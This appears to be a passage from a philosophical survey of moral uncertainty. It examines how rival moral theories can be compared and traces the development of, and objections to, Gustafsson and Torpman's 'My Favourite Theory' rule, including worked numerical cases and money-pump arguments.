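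They could restate the premise as a condition, so that if two theories are comparable, a shared ranking makes their gaps equal. The contradiction would then show that at least one of the three pairs is not comparable. Tarsney thinks it plausible that comparability is transitive, meaning that if T1 is comparable with T2, and T2 with T3, then T1 is comparable with T3. In that case at most one pair can be comparable, and since all three pairs have the same structure, it would be arbitrary to treat one as the exception. If one accepts the condition, this is a good argument that T1, T2 and T3 are incomparable, but it concerns only these three theories.

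The condition is also hard to accept because it rules out the comparisons that seem easiest. One form of utilitarianism counts only human welfare, and another counts the welfare of all sentient creatures equally. MacAskill and colleagues think it obvious that saving a human life has the same value on both. Suppose the options are to save nobody, one human and one chimpanzee, or two of each. If each life a theory counts is worth one unit, the first theory gives these options values of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives them 0, 2 and 4. The gaps are again in the same proportion, so the condition makes one unit on the first theory equal to two on the second, contrary to the obvious comparison. It is more natural to say that the two rankings happen to match, and that only the agreement about human lives is relevant, than to infer that the theories are incomparable. The counterexample therefore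 refutes Sepielli's 2009 method but leaves open whether theories can be compared in some other way.

### Blame and rational choice as common measures

In his thesis, Sepielli replaced background rankings with a method based on connections between moral concepts. His main example is blame, which comes in degrees. Being very angry with someone is presumably the same attitude whichever moral theory is true. If an act warrants the same degree of blame on two theories, we might infer that the reasons against it are equally strong on both. If stealing warrants three times as much blame on one theory as on the other, it is three times as bad on the first theory.

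Hedden compares this with judging how much two people suffer. If both undergo the same painful medical procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, it seems reasonable to treat their suffering as about equal. Humans' shared biology supports that inference, but it isn't obvious that anything similar supports comparisons between moral theories. Hedden adds that Sepielli acknowledged that he hadn't worked out the conceptual connections in detail.

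Gustafsson and Torpman reply that wrongdoing can be blameless. Jackson's case of Jill, the doctor who can't tell which of two drugs is the cure and which is lethal, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that B is in fact the cure:

| Jill's choice | Value of the result | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| A (partial relief) | 90 | none |
| B (complete cure) | 100 | severe |
| C (death) | −100 | severe |

Jill deserves no blame for prescribing A, even though B would have been better. She would deserve severe blame for prescribing B, because she would be gambling with the patient's life, and equally severe blame for prescribing C. The difference in blame between B and C is zero, while the difference in value is 200. Ranking the options by blame also gives the wrong order, since B has the best result but deserves more blame than A.

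A defender of the method could restrict it to people who know all the relevant non-moral facts. An informed Jill would deserve mild blame for withholding the cure and severe blame for killing the patient, which is roughly what the method needs. But this restriction does not help with theories that differ about blame itself. Hedden mentions a theory on which nobody deserves blame, because blame would require a kind of free will that people lack. Measured by blame, no act would be worse than any other on this theory, even though the theory might imply that murder is much worse than theft. A consequentialist theory may recommend blame only where blaming has good effects. If litterers respond to rebukes and people who commit crimes of passion do not, such a theory could call for a stern rebuke for littering and none for a crime of passion. Theories can therefore differ about how much blame an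 act calls for without differing about how wrong it is.

Ross suggested a different measure, which starts from judgements about what it is rational to choose. Suppose a diner must choose between a veal cutlet and a veggie wrap, and is unsure whether Peter Singer is right about animals. On Ross's proposal, saying that a hundred times as much is at stake on Singer's theory as on the traditional one means, among other things, that ordering the wrap is more rational if and only if the diner's credence in Singer's theory exceeds .01. So if we can judge the credence above which the wrap is the more rational choice, we can work out how the stakes compare.

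Hedden objects that this is circular if the comparisons are supposed to tell people what to choose. They might instead serve the more modest aim of making a person's judgements about such cases consistent. Stefan Riedener has proved that if those judgements and each theory's rankings satisfy certain axioms, there is a choice of scales on which the judgements maximize expected value. Hedden doubts that people have enough independent judgements to begin with. Tarsney objects that Ross's procedure doesn't explain *why* so many units on one theory equal a given wrong on another. Gustafsson and Torpman, who also object that the procedure is circular, could add that they judge the diner's case differently, since someone who accepts My Favourite Theory puts the threshold at .5, not .01.

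### Shared values and Sepielli's later position

Ross also suggested looking at the values behind a shared ranking, and Tarsney has developed an approach of this kind. Tarsney's example is Clara, who is certain that she should maximize value and that pleasure is valuable, but is unsure whether beauty has any value of its own. Because she is unsure only about beauty, she can use a unit of pleasure as the common measure. If *p* is her credence that only pleasure matters, the expected value of an option is its pleasure plus (1 − *p*) times its aesthetic value, measured in units that the theory that beauty matters too treats as equal to units of pleasure.

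Suppose that *p* is .6 and that Clara can spend the day at the beach, where she would get 10 units of pleasure, or in a gallery, where she would get 6 units of pleasure and 12 of aesthetic value. The gallery has an expected value of 6 + .4 × 12 = 10.8, and the beach has an expected value of 10. She should go to the gallery, although the beach is better according to her favourite theory.

The comparison depends on Clara's reasons for her views. Suppose she accepts the pleasure-only theory because she thinks some experiences are good whatever anyone's attitude to them, but accepts the rival only on the assumption that morality is the pursuit of whatever people happen to value. Tarsney admits that there is then no obvious reason to think pleasure has the same value on both theories. Sepielli thinks Ross's suggestion improves on background rankings but has a similar flaw, because theories could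 agree about the proportions and about what explains them without being comparable in size.

Comparisons can also be rough. Tarsney's Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that gives people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of people above it. Compared with utilitarianism, the second theory might give more weight to the badly off, less to the well off, or both. But it plausibly gives the badly off at least as much weight as utilitarianism does, and the well off no more. If so, a unit of well-being for a badly off person is worth between 1 and 2 utilitarian units on the second theory, and a unit for a well-off person is worth half as much. Suppose Simone can give 10 units to a well-off person or 9 to a badly off one. Helping the badly off person means a loss of 1 on utilitarianism and a gain of between 4 and 8 on the other theory. If she has equal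 credence in the two theories, she should help the badly off person, because the gain exceeds the loss across the whole range. If she could give the badly off person only 7 units, the loss would be 3 and the gain between 2 and 4, so the comparison would be too rough to determine whom she should help.

In his later position, Sepielli returns to factory farming. As first described, Theory 1 and Theory 2 fix only the proportions between A, B and C, so cruelty to humans could be equally bad on both theories, much worse on Theory 1, or much worse on Theory 2. But imagine a university student who learns about factory farming and comes to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. The student thinks that factory farming might be very bad, and it would be strange to think instead that cruelty to humans might not be so bad. Sepielli infers that the student's credence is divided between two particular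 versions of the theories, on which cruelty to humans is equally bad. The comparison is part of the structure of this pair of theories. Philosophers overlook such features because they usually ask whether to accept or reject a theory outright, and how its gaps compare with a rival's does not affect that decision.

This claim is much more limited than the one Sepielli made in 2009. It involves no general rule for deriving comparisons from shared rankings, so the three-theory counterexample does not affect it. Sepielli also concedes that in many cases comparisons seem impossible or too rough to be useful. But the student's case is enough for critics of My Favourite Theory, because with the credences and values used above, the student should not buy the meat, while My Favourite Theory implies that they should.

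A sceptic may ask why the student is entitled to believe in this pair of theories rather than another pair with the same proportions. The answer seems to be that nothing the student learned was about cruelty to humans, so they had no reason to change their mind about how bad it is. That is convincing for someone who revises one part of a moral outlook, but it doesn't help someone who is undecided between utilitarianism and Kantianism and has never held an outlook that both share.

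Tarsney argues that such hard cases are no reason to give up comparison in the easy ones. A person may think that duties to country and family are incomparable, but nobody concludes from this that investors should stop maximizing their expected returns. Tarsney tentatively suggests a two-level procedure. A person first weighs the theories that are comparable with one another, and only then makes a best guess between the resulting groups. Suppose someone has a credence of .4 in an absolutist theory and .3 in each of two forms of consequentialism that are comparable with each other. Under My Favourite Theory, the person follows the absolutist theory. Under Tarsney's suggestion, they could act on the combined verdict of the consequentialist theories, which have a total credence of .6. Gracely's rule would still be used to choose between groups of theories.

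### A universal scale and amplified theories

Ittay Nissan-Rozen has given a more general argument against comparison, which MacAskill and colleagues set out. On this argument, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C because a theory ranks a guarantee of B as equal to a 50–50 gamble between A and C. Rankings of gambles can fix all the proportions within a theory, but its unit remains arbitrary, so it is meaningless to call a unit on one theory larger than a unit on another. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the argument assumes the value of options on a theory consists only in how the theory ranks them and gambles between them.

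One way to reject this assumption is to posit a universal scale, on which acts would have degrees of wrongness as objects have masses. Although the kilogram is an arbitrary unit, a planet's mass is not arbitrary, so two astronomers who disagree about the mass of every planet are still disagreeing about the same quantity. Rival moral theories would likewise be rival hypotheses about where acts fall on one scale.

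A universal scale allows for amplified theories. One theory is an amplified version of another if all the proportions are the same but every gap is larger. Suppose someone gives the welfare of relatives a weight of 2 and that of strangers a weight of 1, then becomes convinced that everyone counts equally. They might decide that family ties add nothing, so everyone has a weight of 1, or that all human beings are in effect family, so everyone has a weight of 2. Both views rank every option and gamble identically. But disappointment seems fitting on the first view, because their relatives matter less than they had thought, while the second might inspire a sense of connection with strangers.

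The difference also matters under moral uncertainty. Suppose this person has a credence of .2 in the impartial view and .8 in a rival theory that favors the opposite option, with 10 units at stake. If 30 units are at stake on the unamplified impartial view, the credence-weighted stakes favor the rival's option by 8 to 6. On the amplified view, 60 units are at stake, and the weighted stakes favor the impartial option by 12 to 8.

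But if there is one amplified version of utilitarianism, there are infinitely many, one for every multiplier. They all permit the same acts, so the usual arguments about what is right and why may give no reason to prefer one multiplier to another. To calculate an expected value, a person has to divide their credence in utilitarianism among these versions, and some divisions that look reasonable make utilitarianism outweigh any rival with finite stakes, however small their total credence in it. For example, if the multipliers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, each contributes 1/2 to the average multiplier, which is therefore infinite.

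Gustafsson's comparison with foreign exchange also applies here. Having credence in two theories does not determine which amplified versions of them to take seriously, just as holding both pounds and kronor does not determine the exchange rate between them. A universal scale would explain what makes a comparison true, but a person could accept that such a scale exists and still have no idea where utilitarianism and Kantianism belong on it. The person who extended family feeling to strangers is better placed to compare their old and new views, because they can measure the new one against the weight they already gave their relatives.

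## Gustafsson and Torpman's final rule, and Gustafsson's later case against it

The first version of My Favourite Theory assumes that one theory is more credible than all the others. It also treats every option that this theory permits as equally acceptable, even if the person's other theories forbid some of them. Gustafsson and Torpman revised the rule on both points. MacAskill and colleagues say the revisions responded to criticisms that they themselves had made in discussion or unpublished work.

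### Ties between theories

When two theories tie for first place, the simplest amendment lets a person do anything that either of them permits. Jacob Ross objected to settling such a choice by coin flip, and MacAskill and colleagues also find it arbitrary to pick a theory at random. The amendment also has odd results over time. Suppose someone is evenly divided between a theory that requires people to free the animals on a mink farm and a theory that requires them to protect the farmer's property. The amendment lets them open the cages on Monday, as the first theory requires, and help the farmer catch the minks on Tuesday, as the second requires. In a harsher example from MacAskill and colleagues, John is evenly split between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view, and the amended rule allows him to sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday.

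Gustafsson and Torpman therefore added the requirement that, among the theories tied for first place, a person may follow only one that they have not violated more recently than the others. Opening the cages violated the property theory, so on Tuesday the person must follow the animal theory again and leave the minks alone. With two theories, the person chooses only once, because every later conflict adds another violation of the theory they did not choose. They stay with their first choice until their credences change.

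The requirement also stops the money pump that Gustafsson and Torpman used against My Favourite Option. In that case three equally credible theories rank three options in a cycle, and a person who starts with *a*1 ends up with a version of it that is worse on every theory. Under the revised rule, the person can still accept the first two offers:

| Choice | What the person does | Theory violated |
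|---|---|---|
| *a*1 or *a*2 | takes *a*2 | T1 |
| *a*2 or *a*3 | takes *a*3 | T3 |
| *a*3 or the worsened *a*1 | must keep *a*3 | T1 and T3 |

At the last offer, T2 is the only theory that the person has never violated. T2 assigns 2 to *a*3 and −.1 to the worsened *a*1, so the person must refuse the offer. The requirement prevents the cycle only if it excludes T1 as well as T3. If it excluded only the theory violated last, the person could follow T1, which ranks the worsened *a*1 above *a*3, and complete the cycle.

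The drawback is that a person's past now affects what they may do. Two people with the same credences and options can have to act in opposite ways because one of them once opened some cages.

### Ties between options

Suppose a person has a credence of .6 in a theory that permits both *a*1 and *a*2, and .4 in a theory that permits only *a*1. The first version of the rule allows either option. But *a*1 is certainly permissible and *a*2 might be wrong, so choosing *a*2 would mean taking a moral risk for nothing. MacAskill and colleagues appeal here to a principle they call Dominance: one option is more appropriate than another if it is better on some of the person's theories and equally good on the rest.

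A ban on dominated options would resolve this case but not a slightly different one, in which the favourite theory, with a credence of .5, permits both options, a second theory (.4) requires *a*1, and a third (.1) requires *a*2. Neither option dominates the other, but someone who follows the most credible theory when it requires one of the options should presumably follow the next most credible theory when it permits both, and so choose *a*1.

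The final rule does this by ranking a person's theories by credence. The person first sets aside whatever the favourite theory forbids. If several options remain, the person uses the second theory to choose between them, and if it permits them all, the third, and so on. The ranking is lexical, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Theories lower on the list therefore can't overturn the favourite theory's verdict, however much credence they have between them. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this version avoids the problems described so far, but add that it no longer has the appeal of simplicity.

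The rule as they state it still has a gap, because the requirement about past violations covers only theories tied for first place. Suppose a person has a credence of .4 in a theory that is indifferent between all the options in the money pump, and .2 in each of T1, T2 and T3. The favourite theory permits every swap, and the other three are tied and disagree, so none of them can exclude any option. The person may then make every swap and end up with the worsened *a*1, which is worse than the original on three theories and no better on the fourth. Extending the requirement to lower ties would close the gap but add another clause to the rule.

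### What counts as one theory

My Favourite Theory compares credences in whole theories, so its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. Suppose someone can kill one person to save ten, and has a credence of .4 in deontology, which forbids the killing, and .6 in consequentialism, which requires it. Under My Favourite Theory, they should kill. Then they learn of a subtle distinction between two forms of consequentialism and split their .6 equally between them. Deontology is now their favourite theory, at .4 against .3 and .3, so they must not kill, even though both forms of consequentialism still require the killing and the total credence in favour of it is still .6.

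Gustafsson and Torpman answer with a principle for counting theories. A person should regard two views as versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain that they will never face a situation in which the views prescribe different things. Distinctions that could never affect the person's choices then don't affect the number of theories, so the count is no longer arbitrary.

But what the rule requires can depend on remote possibilities. Suppose the two forms of consequentialism differ only about how to run a fish farm. As long as there is some chance that the person will one day run one, the two forms count as separate theories, and the person must follow deontology, which forbids the killing. If the person becomes certain that they never will, the two forms merge into one theory with a credence of .6, and the person must kill. It is hard to see why the chance of running a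 fish farm should affect whether the person should kill.

The principle also divides some outlooks very finely. Suppose a person has a credence of .02 in utilitarianism and divides the remaining .98 equally among 100 versions of Kantianism. The versions might disagree one day, but they all forbid a lie that utilitarianism requires. Each version has a credence of .0098, so utilitarianism is the favourite theory and the person must lie.

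MacAskill and colleagues argue that real people are generally in this position. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one, equally distributed. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but she does not know exactly how fast the extra weight declines as people become better off. The possible versions of prioritarianism give the same verdict on her present choice but different verdicts in a few very rare cases, so they count as separate theories. Her credence in prioritarianism is split among them, and each version gets less than her small credence in utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and she must choose the unequal distribution.

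Gustafsson responds with a dilemma. If the objection is that the equal distribution is much more likely to be right, the objection relies on My Favourite Option, which leads to money pumps. If the objection is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, then there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it in place of their own principle. The second part of this reply is fair against anyone who thinks the rule is hopeless however theories are counted. But it means giving up the 2014 principle without a replacement, and until someone finds one, the rule has no acceptable verdict for Tracy.

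Gustafsson also considers the complaint that the principle is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as a weighting that could have been slightly different. He replies that arbitrariness is a defect in a theory, so the bias may be justified. This seems to count the defect twice. Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism even though she knows that the exact weighting is hard to justify, so her credence already accounts for the arbitrariness.

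Tarsney's two-level procedure, which Gustafsson calls Coarse-Grained My Favourite Theory, groups theories by whether they are comparable. Tracy's 98 per cent credence in prioritarianism would presumably fall into a single group. The procedure handles her case better than the 2014 rule, but it needs the comparisons between theories that the 2014 rule was designed to avoid. If utilitarianism is also comparable with prioritarianism, Tracy has only one group and should maximize expected moral value.

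### The argument from new evidence

Gustafsson and Torpman's main argument for the rule was that it prescribes consistent choices over time without comparing theories. Gustafsson grants that if the favourite theory can itself be money-pumped, someone who follows it can be too, but he attributes this to the theory rather than the rule. A more important limitation is that the rule ensures consistency only while the person's credences stay fixed. People who think about ethics change their minds, and in 2022 Gustafsson used this to argue against the rule.

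Gustafsson wrote the 2022 paper alone. Torpman had turned to other subjects. In the preface to the doctoral dissertation *Libertarianism and Climate Change* (2016), Torpman thanks Gustafsson for supporting "my excluded work on moral uncertainty". The directory PhilPeople still lists moral uncertainty among Torpman's specializations, but most of the post-2014 publications listed there are on climate ethics. In *En konservativ etik?* (2025), Torpman tries to work out what a conservative ethics would consist of. Torpman neither renews nor withdraws the defence of My Favourite Theory in any of this work.

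In Gustafsson's case, a person has a credence of .5 in each of two theories. They know that a newly published paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not which. Whichever theory the argument supports will rise to .6, and the other will fall to .4. The person will then choose between going up and going down, with values that depend on the news:

| News | Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
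| supports T1 | up | 5 | 1 |
| supports T1 | down | 4 | 4 |
| supports T2 | up | 1 | 5 |
| supports T2 | down | 4 | 4 |

If the news supports T1, T1 becomes the favourite theory and ranks going up higher, by 5 to 4. If the news supports T2, T2 becomes the favourite and also ranks going up higher. Anyone who follows My Favourite Theory will therefore go up whatever the news.

To evaluate this plan, suppose first that T1 is true. The probability that T1 is true and the news supports it is .5 × .6 = .3. Dividing by the initial credence in T1, which is .5, gives a probability of .6 that the news will support T1 if T1 is true. The expected values on T1 are:

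- always up: .6 × 5 + .4 × 1 = 3.4
- always down: .6 × 4 + .4 × 4 = 4

The table is symmetrical, so the figures on T2 are the same. Before the news arrives, the person can see that always going down is better in expectation whichever theory is true, but the rule requires them to go up. The same happens whenever the expected shift in credence is less than .25. Gustafsson concludes that we should reject the rule, because being unsure which theory is true gives no reason to follow a plan that is worse on both.

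The argument raises the objection from stakes again without comparing stakes across theories. In a single choice like Different Stakes, the critic needs a common scale for the two theories. Here, the gain and the loss can be compared within each theory. According to T1, there is a gain of one unit if the news supports T1 and a loss of three if it supports T2. According to T2, the gain and loss are swapped.

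This charge is weaker than a money pump, which ends in an outcome that is certainly worse. Someone who always goes up loses only in expectation, and may be lucky and get 5 instead of 4. The argument also assumes that expected value matters on each theory. But a person who is certain that one of two such theories is true can hardly dismiss an expected loss according to both.

A critic could object to the figure of .6 that the truth of a moral theory does not seem to cause the publication of arguments for it, so each kind of news has a probability of .5 whichever theory is true. Always going up would then do even worse, with an expected value of 3. Gustafsson rejects this calculation because it would also count against maximizing expected moral value when theories are comparable. Suppose that the news will raise the probability of one theory to .75, and that going up is worth 5 on the supported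 theory and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 2 and 6 respectively. After the news, going up has an expected value of .75 × 5 + .25 × 1 = 4, and going down has .75 × 2 + .25 × 6 = 3. But if each kind of news has a probability of .5, always going up has an expected value of 3 on each theory, and always going down has 4.

It is also odd that the person's options depend on which theory the news supports. Gustafsson removes this feature in a longer case, where an independent random event determines the options. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. Going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the random event determines which. Under the rule, the person should go up only when going up is worth 7 on the newly favoured theory. With a shift of .1, this plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always going down.

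### Resolute choice and the rival rules

A defender could reply that people should adopt a plan at the start and stick to it (resolute choice). Before the news, T1 recommends going up if the news supports T1 and down otherwise, while T2 recommends the reverse. Neither recommends always going up, the plan that causes the trouble, so a resolute version of My Favourite Theory would forbid it. T1's plan has an expected value of 4.6 on T1 and 2.8 on T2, which is not worse on both theories than always going down.

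Gustafsson replies that the resolute person would have to ignore new moral evidence. Someone who adopted T1's plan would go on following T1 even after learning of a compelling argument for T2, which does not seem conscientious. He also sees no evident reason why a plan's value at one earlier moment should govern later choices.

The second answer relies on Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's principle that whether an option is a conscientious choice does not depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for ties seems to conflict with this principle, because it considers whether a person has violated a theory, and that depends on alternatives the person had at the time but no longer has. The 2022 argument does not rely on this conflict, because the person always has a single favourite theory when they have to choose.

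My Favourite Option, Lockhart's equalizing method and the method that equalizes variance all require the same plan, because with two options and two theories they all select the option that the more credible theory ranks higher. So does the Borda rule, which comes from voting theory. It scores an option on each theory by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and weights the scores by credence. After news that supports T1, going up scores .6 − .4 = .2 and going down scores −.2. If these scoring methods ranked whole plans from the starting point, they would recommend always going down, but would then violate separability.

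Gustafsson thinks no rule that avoids comparing theories can do better. Without such comparisons, the choice after the news involves only two options, two theories with opposite recommendations, and a slightly higher credence in one of them. It is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more likely theory. Someone who does this will go up whichever news they receive.

### Living with an arbitrary exchange rate

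Maximizing expected moral value avoids this problem as long as the person keeps the same exchange rate between the theories. Let one unit on T2 be worth *k* units on T1. After news that supports T1, going up is better only if .6 × 1 > .4 × 3*k*, so *k* must be less than ½. After news that supports T2, going up is better only if .6*k* > .4 × 3, so *k* must be more than 2. No single rate satisfies both conditions, so the person will never adopt the plan of always going up.

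Gustafsson still believes that such rates are arbitrary. Even so, maximizing expected moral value might be the best approach available, since an arbitrary rate gives a person's choices enough structure to rule out a plan that is worse on every theory. The only alternative Gustafsson leaves open is that rationality requires certainty in a single moral theory, which need not be the true one. Gustafsson admits that this doesn't much help someone who is already unsure.

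The guarantee fails if the exchange rate changes. A person who used a rate of .4 after news that supports T1 and 3 after news that supports T2 would always go up. If no rate is correct, the person's main reason for keeping yesterday's rate is that changing it could commit them to a dominated plan. A resolute chooser has a similar reason for keeping yesterday's plan, and Gustafsson did not accept that reason. The fixed rate is easier to defend in one respect, because someone who keeps it can still change their credences in response to new moral evidence.
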